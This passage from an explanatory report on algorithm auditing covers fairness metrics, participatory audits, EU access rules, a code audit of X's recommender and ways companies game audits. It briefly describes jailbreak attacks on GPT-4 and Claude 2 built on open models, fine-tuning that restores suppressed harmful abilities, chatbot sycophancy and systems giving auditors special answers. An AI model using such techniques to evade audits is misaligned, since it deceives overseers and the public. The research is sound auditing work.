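Staff can also create a disparity that is not in the score. When Kentucky introduced a risk score for bail decisions, release rates rose more for White defendants than for Black defendants, although within any one county they rose about equally for both. Judges in mostly White rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban ones. For example, if a rural county with 900 White and 100 Black defendants releases 20 percentage points more of each group, and an urban county with 500 of each releases 5 points more, the combined release rate rises by about 15 points for White defendants and 7.5 for Black defendants.

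Narayanan gives three reasons why correcting an algorithm's statistics often fails to help. The disparity may result from a failing institution. People may have no way to appeal, as when Dutch officials used an automated system to accuse families of welfare fraud, a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. Or the dispute may be political. In 2016, White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it chose the areas based on cost and efficiency, but no formula can determine how much a retailer must do to make up for segregation.

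Narayanan's main example of how bias audits can miss what matters is hiring. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed such audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its tool predicts job performance. Journalists found that Retorio, a video-interview tool, gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf. A tool like that could treat men and women identically and still be useless. Employers also use such tools mostly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and comparing groups within a single tool will not detect the burden this puts on people who apply for those jobs.

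The phrase "category error" is too strong for some measures. Although a false negative rate for the software alone describes only the software, an impact ratio calculated from the hospital's final shortlist reflects the parser, the model and the recruiters together. The Kentucky finding itself came from comparing groups by their release rates instead of their scores. The textbook's position is easier to defend. It holds that fairness measures can alert an auditor to discrimination, but that nobody should treat them as targets.

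Narayanan's claim that the fairness movement has prevented little harm also needs some caution. He concedes that Facebook changed how it delivers adverts, that Amazon scrapped a résumé screener biased against women, and that British police altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer areas. When a company fixes a biased model before release, there is no scandal, so public cases probably understate the successes. He also admits that it is hard to test whether bias audits delay deeper reform.

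His most useful point for auditors is that software needs an explicit goal at the start, whereas officials often work out what they value only by comparing actual policies. Engineers may pick whatever goal is easy to measure. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing the predictions against actual costs would not have exposed the problem. Researchers needed statistics to find it, but they first had to doubt that cost was the right target.

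### Treating a prediction as an intervention

Thirty-five researchers, Narayanan among them, developed a related argument in a working paper. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that an organisation that starts using predictions has changed its policy. The policy should therefore be judged by its effect:

effect = average outcome with the tool − average outcome without it

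An accurate tool can have almost no effect. Suppose a college has 100 counselling places and two groups of 100 students.

| | Dropouts without counselling | Dropouts with counselling | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Group B | 40 | 20 | 20 |

A college that uses a model to correctly rank students by their risk of dropping out gives all the counselling to group A and prevents two dropouts. Counselling group B instead would have prevented ten times as many. Group A might consist of students who have already decided to leave and start companies, an example adapted from Narayanan.

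An evaluator should compare the tool with what the organisation would use without it, which is normally priority categories or staff judgement. Liu and colleagues would also count the whole cost of building and maintaining a model, since the college could have spent the money on more counsellors. Staff also have to act on the predictions for the tool to make a difference. In one large pilot, caseworkers for the unemployed largely ignored a tool that recommended training and job programmes.

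The argument is convincing, but an auditor may struggle to apply it. New Jersey began requiring judges to consider a risk score in 2017, when it also almost eliminated cash bail, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Experiments avoid that problem but take time. A trial of data-driven advising at Georgia State University lasted six years, and over such a period the hospital's software supplier might replace its language model several times.

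Measuring an effect also doesn't settle whether the goal was right. A risk score could help a state detain more of the people it wants to detain, even if it shouldn't detain them. Research can inform the choice of goal, though. Narayanan cites a survey that asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. The researchers concluded that even short detention does so much harm that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it.

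### Swapping people's adverts

Most audits vary what goes into an algorithm and record what comes out. A sociotechnical audit also varies what the algorithm shows people and records how they respond. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and tried the method on targeted advertising, with 244 paid participants who installed a browser extension.

In the first week, the extension only recorded the adverts each person received. The researchers then paired participants at random and, in the second week, showed each person the adverts meant for their partner. The extension collected more than 500,000 adverts and logged views and clicks. After each week, participants answered questions about a sample of the adverts, including how interesting they found them and whether they felt represented in them.

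People responded better to their own adverts than to their partner's on every measure, which supports the industry's case for targeting. But after a week of seeing their partner's adverts, they responded better to them than they had before. Lam and colleagues infer that much of the benefit of targeting may come from repetition, which would weaken the case for collecting so much personal data. Researchers could not have detected this change in users by recording adverts alone.

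The study lasted only one week and measured interest and clicks, not purchases. The extension also changed only what participants saw, so the results can't be used to predict what advertisers would do if they lost their data. In some fields the method can't be used at all. As Lam and colleagues acknowledge, nobody could ethically make judges sentence real defendants with a series of different algorithms.

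### Audits by people without training

In participatory audits, the people a system affects help decide what counts as a problem. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts that earlier tests for housing and job discrimination often began as collaborations between researchers and communities, and that scholars have since criticised the field for moving away from such collaboration.

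For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people in three workshops to examine a search engine for Wikipedia. For the query "famous doctor", a ranking model that matches by meaning scored a perfect 1 on nDCG, the measure of ranking quality, while simple keyword matching scored 0.09. Participants agreed that the model's results were relevant, but noticed that the people in them were mostly men and mostly European.

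Before the main tasks, the researchers had prepared participants to notice this imbalance by showing them a search for "chemist" meant to prompt thoughts about bias and representation. A measure of exposure by gender would also have found the imbalance. The participants contributed by saying which further measure mattered to them.

Participants were worse at detecting sabotage. The researchers had inserted the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" into an unrelated biography, which lifted it from 17th place into the top five results for the painkiller Tylenol. Participants accepted the results until the organisers prompted them several times to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues attribute this to participants having come to trust the model during the earlier tasks.

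In a larger study of public-sector AI, *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people evaluated descriptions of 13 government decision systems. Participants applied their values consistently, adjusted their judgements to the context, and rated risks much as experts did. They also identified which groups a system might harm and which values were in conflict, information that error rates don't provide. But people who recognised a bias often did not make it a priority for the system's design. The instructions may have influenced the answers, because they showed a fictional social worker reasoning about a hiring tool with the community in mind.

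Lay auditors can add to experts' lists of harms. In *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston (2026) report that participants who discussed two health applications named effects missing from existing classifications, but needed help working out how to measure these effects.

People also rank problems differently than a formula does. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects everyday situations in which AI agents made different choices when they played people of different races, genders or politics. Five hundred Americans compared pairs of these cases and chose which deserved review first. They gave priority to high-stakes situations and ones that many people face, and cared less about the size of the disparity, which is all an impact ratio measures.

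Some participants shared the stereotypes they were supposed to catch. In one case, agents playing women were more likely than those playing men to set off a siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, but another found it realistic.

Belonging to the affected group may help with that, but the evidence is thin. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, gave 16 queer conference-goers half an hour to analyse four types of system. One group asked who had defined "sexually explicit" for an image filter, and whose norms the definition reflected. An accuracy test uses that definition without examining it. Another group qualified its own criticism of therapy chatbots, because a young person in a hostile home may have no safer source of support. Pranav and colleagues did not run a technical audit of the same systems, and they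 acknowledge they cannot prove their method finds more. The groups all used the same worksheet, which may explain why they reached similar conclusions.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

The EU has put part of this approach into law. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. As adopted in 2024, the article applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services, and to deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to assess a hiring tool that an ordinary private company could use without this assessment.

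The hospital must describe how it will use the tool, identify the groups affected, assess the risks to them, and plan how to reduce harm and handle complaints. This could reveal problems that an impact ratio misses. For example, if the hospital listed parents of young children as an affected group, it might notice that they abandon the long application form.

An organisation could also complete the assessment without speaking to any applicants, because the Act encourages the participation of affected groups only "where appropriate". Ragnedda and Ruiu would make participation compulsory for important public uses. They would also have auditors establish who chose the system's goal, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who bears the consequences of its errors, and who can contest a decision. The obligation to carry out the assessment starts in December 2027 with the other rules for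 these systems, so there is no record yet of what the assessments find.

### Who speaks for the people affected

Organisations that consult the public still choose whom to ask. In a survey of people who develop AI, 32% thought their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved any of those people (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*).

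Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied 22 documents about three American systems. One system scores families for the risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county said community engagement had been a priority and counted six meetings about the project. It named service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as outside participants. The families the tool scores do not appear as participants in any of the documents.

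Pandey and Saxena call this a "legibility trap", in which agencies record what they can count, such as meetings, and filter out demands not to use a system at all. In Detroit, residents told the city council that police were using racially biased facial recognition on a mostly Black city. The council heard them but renewed the contract. Minutes are often incomplete, so the documents cannot prove that no affected family attended a meeting in Allegheny. The theory is also hard to disprove, because Pandey and Saxena interpret even partial success as the trap moving elsewhere.

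That partial success, in Oakland, California, is the best reply to the objection. The city council there must by law consider a privacy commission's recommendation and decide that the benefits outweigh the costs before it approves surveillance technology, although it can reject the commission's advice. A right to be consulted is much less useful without information and paid help. The commission consists of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents it asked for.

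Opening an audit to everyone doesn't guarantee representation. The Eticas Foundation objects that crowdsourced audits exclude communities with poor access to technology and shift the work onto users who may lack the skills to do it.

### Pass marks, repeatability and cost

A workshop produces a list of concerns, and a company cannot tell when it has dealt with enough of them, whereas a regulator can compare an impact ratio with 0.8. An auditor who declares a policy unjust may also be making a decision that belongs to elected politicians. Ragnedda and Ruiu reply that whoever set the system's goal made a policy choice, and that the auditor's task is to make that choice visible so that those with authority can answer for it.

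Parts of such an audit could have a pass mark. An auditor could submit 20 applications, each with an error planted in the hospital's records, ask for corrections, and count how many a recruiter fixes within two weeks. The hospital could commit to a minimum number beforehand. There is no such threshold for whether the hospital should use software to screen nurses at all, and an auditor can only report who made that decision and why.

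Repeatability is a more serious weakness. Another sixteen people might have raised different concerns, and a facilitator's example can steer the discussion. Technical audits have a similar problem. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) notes that current audits of algorithms can be hard to reproduce and that their results can quickly go out of date. But researchers can rerun a technical audit's script. The nearest equivalent for group discussions is to give separate groups the same material and publish where they disagree. Alexander and colleagues did some of this when they showed many participants the same 30 pairs of cases to measure agreement.

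*Why am I seeing this* (2024) warns that audits with real users take a lot of time and resources, as a six-year trial certainly does. Workshops are much cheaper. Rezk and colleagues paid their 21 participants £40 each, or £840 in total, and Alexander and colleagues paid 500 people $3 each, or $1,500, though neither figure includes the researchers' time. The hospital could afford to pay a dozen rejected applicants for an afternoon before deciding what its next bias test should measure.

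## How much access an auditor needs

An auditor can compare how many men and women a hiring tool advances from the results alone, but an investigator needs the tool's internal records to explain why it rejected a particular nurse. A discrimination specialist and a safety investigator can therefore disagree about what access the software firm should have to give, though each is right about their own work. Problems arise when an auditor makes a claim that requires a kind of access they didn't have.

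### What each kind of access can support

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the system's code, parameters or internal workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) added the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how developers built a system and how people use it. This covers documents, training data, internal test results, help from staff and records of the system in use. The paper also puts source code in this group, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) counts it as white-box, which seems more natural.

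Writers use "grey-box" for different kinds of access between black-box and white-box. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of the model, such as the probabilities behind its answers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs and instructions but not the parameters, which is what a company has when it runs somebody else's model. The firm that makes the hospital's screening tool has this kind of access to the language model it licenses. A regulator investigating after an incident typically starts with black-box access and depends on the companies for the rest.

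| Claim about the hiring tool | Black-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reacts to an applicant's name | Yes, with paired résumés | Yes, and may show what inside the model responds | No |
| It advances fewer of the hospital's female applicants | Only if the auditor can rerun the real applications | Same as black-box | Yes, from records of outcomes |
| The gap has a particular cause | Partly, by changing one input at a time | Often, if access covers the parser as well as the model | Sometimes, by tracing it to training data or a design decision |
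| It has no hidden failure of a certain kind | No | Stronger evidence, but rarely proof | No, but documents suggest where to look |
| The firm tested for bias before release | No | No | Yes, from test reports and interviews |
| The audited version is the one in use | Only if the auditor tests the live tool, and only for that moment | No, if the auditor receives a copy | Yes, if the deployment records are reliable |

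Records of outcomes count as outside-the-box because they come from the hospital's use of the tool, although they reveal nothing about how it works.

### The case for looking inside

A tester can try only a tiny share of the inputs a system might receive. A hiring tool might, for example, wrongly reject any résumé that contains two particular phrases together. Ten thousand common phrases form about 50 million pairs, so a test with 24,000 résumés would probably miss the fault. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box tests can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can guarantee its absence without further assumptions.

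An auditor who has a system's parameters can search for failures more efficiently. For many systems, she can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use the result to move step by step towards a failure. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on an openly available model, then found that they also worked on the closed ones. This shows that white-box methods are powerful, and that outsiders can sometimes use them without having the target's parameters.

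Auditors with deeper access can also train a copy of the model further on a few new examples. This can bring back harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove, so it shows whether they are gone or only suppressed. Deeper access also lets auditors test components separately, whereas someone who sees only a chatbot's refusal can't tell whether the model declined to answer or a filter blocked its output.

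As an example of studying a model's internal activity, Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that may tell users what they want to hear. If software cannot detect from that activity whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably isn't adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor could look for an applicant's sex in a hiring model in the same way, but finding it would not prove that the model uses it. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that thorough explanations have so far covered only simple tasks.

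### When results are enough

Cen and Alur argue that every audit should include at least black-box access, because relying only on other kinds of access can mislead an auditor. The same training data can produce models that behave quite differently, depending on the developer's settings and the random numbers at the start of training, so an auditor who studies only the data or the training procedure may learn little about the finished model. Black-box testing, which they compare to crash-testing a car, also works on any model design, so an auditor can repeat the test when a supplier replaces the model.

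Supporters of outside tests accept that these tests cannot reveal what developers intended or how carefully they worked. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An outside test might have detected more angry posts in the feed, but an auditor who could read the formula could have asked about the weight years earlier.

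Both positions make the necessary access depend on the claim, so they are closer than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests. Results are most clearly enough when the claim is about a gap between groups. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses demographic parity, the difference between two groups' selection rates, because an auditor can estimate it from inputs and outputs alone.

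An auditor needs fewer records when it can see more detailed outputs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) simulates an auditor that keeps drawing records until it has enough evidence for a verdict. For one model, the auditor needed 2,349 records on average when it saw only yes-or-no decisions, and 708 when it saw the raw numbers behind them. Unlike a bare "yes", the raw number shows whether an applicant passed barely or easily. The size of the reduction varied with how close the true fairness gap was to the legal limit.

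The quality of the records also matters. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health insurance coverage. The auditor received either totals, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. When the auditor had individual records, removing or disguising data to protect privacy could greatly increase the audit's error rate, even for simple comparisons between groups.

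Such privacy protection distorts results most for small groups. If a company adds random noise that changes the number of people who advanced by five, the selection rate moves by half a percentage point in a group of 1,000 applicants but by 29 points in a group of 17. Artificial records that imitate the real ones carry a similar risk, because the software that generates them may leave out unusual people, who more often belong to minorities.

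### Why companies limit access

According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers largely decide who may test their systems and in what form. Researchers who probe a model may lose their access or face legal threats. Zaccour and colleagues cite AlgorithmWatch, a research group that ended an investigation of Instagram's algorithms under corporate pressure. Even evaluators whom developers invite get days rather than weeks for their work, and limited information that they often cannot verify, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

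Companies give three main reasons for limiting auditors' access. The first is trade secrets. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable secret behind a commercial model, and the risk assessment rules in California's privacy law do not require businesses to reveal trade secrets. The second is privacy, since an auditor who receives applicants' files learns about people who never agreed to share their information with an auditor. The third is security. A thief who copied a model's parameters could run it without safeguards, and a spammer who knew a filter's exact threshold could stay just below it.

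An auditor can examine a system without publishing or copying it, even when there are good reasons not to publish everything. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors run their own tests while the parameters stay on the company's servers. Where that is too restrictive, auditors could work at the company's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements would cover what they see. Developers already trust their own staff with the same secrets, even though competitors regularly try to hire them.

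A secure interface is hard to build, because a company can release information that looks harmless but lets somebody reconstruct the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to contest particular requests. Trade secrets seem to be the weakest reason for refusing access in general. Davis and colleagues point out that many other industries have intellectual property to protect and still admit auditors, and that authorities in a shared audit programme for medical devices get full access. Nearly three quarters of the 58 AI audits they reviewed took an internal approach.

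Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. That is often true for measuring an average error rate, but it is less convincing for a rare failure that the tests never triggered.

### What a notified body may see

Annex VII of the AI Act gives notified bodies access in stages. They begin with the technical documentation. Where relevant, and only as far as their task requires, they also get full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate.

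A notified body can examine the model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking compliance, including further tests, and found them insufficient. It must give reasons for its request, and the rules on trade secrets still apply.

This order protects companies and spares auditors unnecessary work, but it can leave rare failures undetected. If a black-box test misses one, the notified body could see only good results and have no grounds to ask for access to the model. The hospital's screening tool won't reach even the first stage, because its maker assesses it without a notified body.

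### Researchers' rights and the fine on X

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives regulators and researchers rights to information from the largest platforms. Regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender system works. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers apply to the platform for data that are already public, such as posts, but must first satisfy a national regulator that they meet the legal conditions if they want restricted data. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* gives personal recommendation histories and internal documents as examples of restricted data. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) note that Article 40 does not mention source code but does not exclude it either.

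On both routes, the research must help detect, identify or understand systemic risks in the EU, or assess what platforms do about them. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* reports that platforms have read this condition narrowly to refuse requests for public data. Platforms also choose which account types, details and past records to supply.

In its first decision to penalise a platform under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission fined X €120 million (*Commission Decision of 5.12.2025*, 2025). Restrictions on researchers' access to data accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists the other breaches as X's deceptive paid checkmark and its inadequate archive of adverts.

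Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* reports that X rejected some applicants only because they were based outside the EU, although they were studying risks inside it. X told others that their work was not solely about systemic risks, when it appeared to be. Successful applicants normally got six months' access to a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter's academic programme had allowed. X's terms also banned scraping. The Commission found that X's eligibility rules, reviews, quotas and scraping ban all broke the law, but did not find that the length of access did.

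The Commission has since accepted commitments from X, described in Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. X will provide free access, process applications much faster, supply appropriate volumes of data and state in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape public data. It has six months to carry out the plan, and an outside auditor will check it. X will still screen applicants, so access will depend heavily on how it judges eligibility.

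### How requests fared in 2026

A researcher's chances of getting access to public data depend heavily on the platform. According to conference notes on the research blog snurb.info, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Some of the tracking behind such figures relies on voluntary reports from researchers, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The portal for requesting restricted data opened only in October 2025, after the Commission adopted the detailed rules that July, according to *Puppets or partners?* (2026). By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests but none had obtained any data, according to a Commission official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). On 19 May, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to help launch the first requests,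 according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026).

Ireland matters most because most of the largest platforms have their EU base there. The law firm Matheson noted in 2026 that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to demand data for researchers, and that it had reportedly rejected one application. The seven months without any data may be due more to the procedure being new than to platforms resisting, since few requests had reached a platform.

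Applicants also have to justify exactly which data they need before they have seen what a company holds. *Puppets or partners?* argues that researchers denied broad access by platforms may not know enough to make a precise request. It proposes a legal minimum of data that every platform must provide. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) published the lessons of their own rejected request to help later applicants prepare better requests.

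### Reading X's code

X has voluntarily published much of its recommender's code, which is unusual. When it first did so in 2023, Musk said that anyone interested would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. In November 2026 Bekavac and Mayer released an audit of the version X published in September 2025. Code audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of algorithm auditing that found only one in which researchers had read source code, and that study did not concern a recommender system.

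The release contains about 615,000 lines, too many to read from beginning to end. Bekavac and Mayer therefore used a "backwards walk", which starts from what the user sees:

1. List the parts that X describes as active or new.
2. Begin with the code that assembles the For You feed, and find the connection to each part.
3. Set aside any part that the current feed's code never reaches.
4. Trace each remaining signal back to its source, until the code explains it or the trail leaves the release.
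5. Classify each part by how much an auditor can see, and record every dead end.

A dead end is something that the running code depends on but the release does not contain. The classification has four levels.

| Class | What the auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours are dropped before scoring |
| II: parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values in use | Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose part of their score |
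| III: interface only | That the code calls another service, and what comes back | Labels from Grok, X's language model |
| IV: opaque | A name | A table of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into feeds |

Bekavac and Mayer followed one kind of post through the system: a reply by a paying, "Blue-verified" user, considered for somebody who does not follow that user. The code gathers such posts from about 35 sources and removes old ones and duplicates. An external model then predicts how likely the viewer is to engage with the post in each of 15 ways, and the code combines the predictions:

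score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

By default, the code multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving about 56% of the original score. But the release contains neither the model that makes the predictions nor the weights X uses. All 30 published weights are set to zero, so the published formula would give every post a score of zero. In 2023, by contrast, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, according to a document accompanying the code.

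The audit found 13 dead ends, three in Class II, six in Class III and four in Class IV. They include the ranking models, the real weights, the source of the evergreen table and the switches that determine which parts run. An auditor therefore cannot establish which behaviour the feed rewards or whether paying for verification increases an author's reach. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of Blue-verified authors by four for their followers and by two for other users. The 2025 version no longer applies those boosts, but it still passes an author's verification status to the hidden ranking model.

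X had left old code in the release, including 36 references to settings that no longer exist there. These looked like further dead ends, but in the third step of the walk Bekavac and Mayer found that the current feed never reaches them. Without that check, they would have made the serious mistake of reporting gaps in code that the published feed no longer uses.

Adding Grok made the system harder to audit. When X switches it on, Grok attaches 13 pieces of information to each post, including whether the post is spam, violent or low quality. Four filters can then remove posts labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. An auditor can read the filters but not the instructions or definitions behind the labels, so she can't tell what qualifies as spam. X's 2023 classifier for abusive posts was also incomplete, but its design and eight labels were public.

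Grok also labels posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict that. But if X turns on a logging setting, the system records how many posts of each kind it showed each user. The release does not show whether X has turned it on or who uses the records.

Publishing Grok's instructions and parameters would only partly help auditors, because a language model may label the same post differently the second time. To check a past decision, they would also need the label that X stored. For the rest of the system, Bekavac and Mayer ask for the real weights and switches, a list of the live code, and releases that are updated as the running system changes.

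The findings describe the published code, and outsiders cannot confirm that X runs it. They also don't cover the rewritten version X published in January 2026, so today's feed may work differently. The method is still useful for requests under Article 40. A researcher who knows that the feed depends on 30 hidden weights can ask for those weights, which is much easier to justify than a request for "the algorithm".

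### When a company's own figures disagree

Wider access helps less if the data that companies hand over are wrong. The Digital Services Act offers an unusual way to check, because platforms must send a record of each moderation decision to a public database and also publish totals in periodic reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two sources for eight large platforms in the second half of 2025, using 630 million database records. The totals should match for decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules.

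| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

For decisions that followed users' reports of illegal content, Snapchat's error was in the opposite direction, with about 1.76 million in the database and 2,961 in its report. X marked nearly all its database records as decisions made without automation on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. They gave X the lowest possible score, 1 out of 5, for its database records and 4.67 for its reports. The mismatched totals don't depend on these scores, which involve judgement.

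Some figures look wrong on their own. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. It also reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.0015. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches, so this system would miss 99.85% of them. Its accuracy could still be high because most items are harmless. Readers of the report can't tell whether the software is that poor or YouTube calculated recall in an unusual way.

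The EU had introduced common templates for the reports in July 2025 to prevent such problems. Trujillo and colleagues found that the templates made the format more uniform, but that platforms still interpreted terms such as "automated" differently. They suspect that separate teams or systems within a company produce the two sets of figures.

If the figures don't match, either at least one is wrong or they count different things, but the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Matching figures are only weak evidence of accuracy, since both could come from the same faulty log. Outsiders cannot look up posts they know a platform has removed, because the database does not identify individual posts. An auditor with access to the platform's internal records could draw a random sample of removed posts and check that each has an entry.

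## Whether an audit holds when the audited company wants to pass

Complete access doesn't help an auditor much if the company changes what the auditor finds. Meta keeps a public library of the adverts on its platforms, and Japanese regulators searched it for scams. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam adverts it found. The library looked cleaner to the regulators, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its adverts systematically.

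Most companies want to pass their audits, and they can improve their chances without lying outright by shaping what the auditor measures, choosing the data, or choosing the auditor.

### The same harm with a lower score

Suppose a regulator limits the average harm score of the videos that a platform recommends to children. Software scores each video from 0 to 1, and the average may not exceed 0.20. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows how a platform could meet such a limit while recommending only harmful videos.

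A platform can often present the same content in several ways, for example with a different caption, thumbnail or summary. These variants may be equally harmful, but the software may recognise one and miss another. The table shows three items from an invented catalogue.

| Item | Software's score | Score after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless video | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Harmful video, original variant | 0.95 | 0.95 |
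| Same harmful video, altered variant | 0.15 | 0.95 |

If the platform recommends only the altered variant, its average score is 0.15 and it passes, although all its recommendations are harmful. Burnat and Davidson prove that any metric that scores variants separately has this weakness whenever two variants of one harmful item get different scores.

Their fix is to give all variants of an item the highest score that any of them receives. The auditor first publishes which variants count as equivalent. The altered video then scores 0.95, so the platform gains nothing by swapping variants and has to recommend fewer harmful videos to pass. In the invented catalogue, the most engaging mix that still passes is 7.4% harmful.

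An auditor doesn't know which mix a platform will choose, so Burnat and Davidson also derive a limit that holds for every mix:

harmful exposure ≤ average repaired score / coverage

Coverage is the lowest repaired score of any harmful item. In the catalogue it is 0.85, because one harmful item scores no higher than that in any variant. Every harmful recommendation therefore scores at least 0.85. If the average score over all recommendations is 0.20, at most 0.20 / 0.85, or about 23.5%, of them can be harmful. The actual share is lower, at 7.4%, because harmless videos also score above zero and account for part of the average.

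With coverage of 0.10, the formula gives 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.0, or 200%. At most 100% of recommendations can be harmful, so this limit is no use to the auditor. The catalogue has this problem without the repair, because one altered variant scores only 0.10. The repair can't help if the software misses every variant of a harmful item. Burnat and Davidson advise auditors to report such items separately and leave them out of the overall limit.

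Using the average score of an item's variants instead of the highest would also stop the platform from gaining by swapping variants, but coverage would fall to 0.475 and the limit would rise to 0.42. Using the highest score is the mildest correction that treats all variants alike and never lowers a score.

The limit also depends on people judging correctly which variants are harmful. If each variant has up to an 18% chance of being mislabelled, the auditor has to add 0.18 to the limit. With coverage of 0.90, the limit becomes 0.20 / 0.90 + 0.18, or about 0.40. The 18% maximum has to hold for every variant, not just on average, because the platform could recommend mostly the variants that the auditor got wrong.

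The proof doesn't cover platforms that cheat by bargaining over the rules, interfering with the labels, attacking the scoring software or creating variants outside the published list. New variants seem the hardest to prevent, since anybody can write another caption in seconds. The proof also leaves out sampling error, which a real auditor would face because they would see only some of the recommendations.

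Burnat and Davidson tested the repair on 500 random synthetic catalogues, in which they gave every harmful item an altered variant with a low score and slightly higher engagement. The most engaging mix that passed was entirely harmful under the original metric and 11.6% harmful on average after the repair. These results show that the repair works where this problem exists, but they don't measure how often real platforms have it.

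### Special answers for the auditor

A company can also answer an auditor differently from its customers. Suppose an auditor sends the hospital's screening tool 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and allows a gap of 5 percentage points between their selection rates. The true gap is 6 points. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a point, so the software firm can pass by changing two answers. Godinot and colleagues give the general formula:

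changes needed ≥ (true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that if a company knows the audit's questions and fairness measure, an auditor with access to only one interface cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the threshold. The auditor learns that the interface complies, but not whether the product does.

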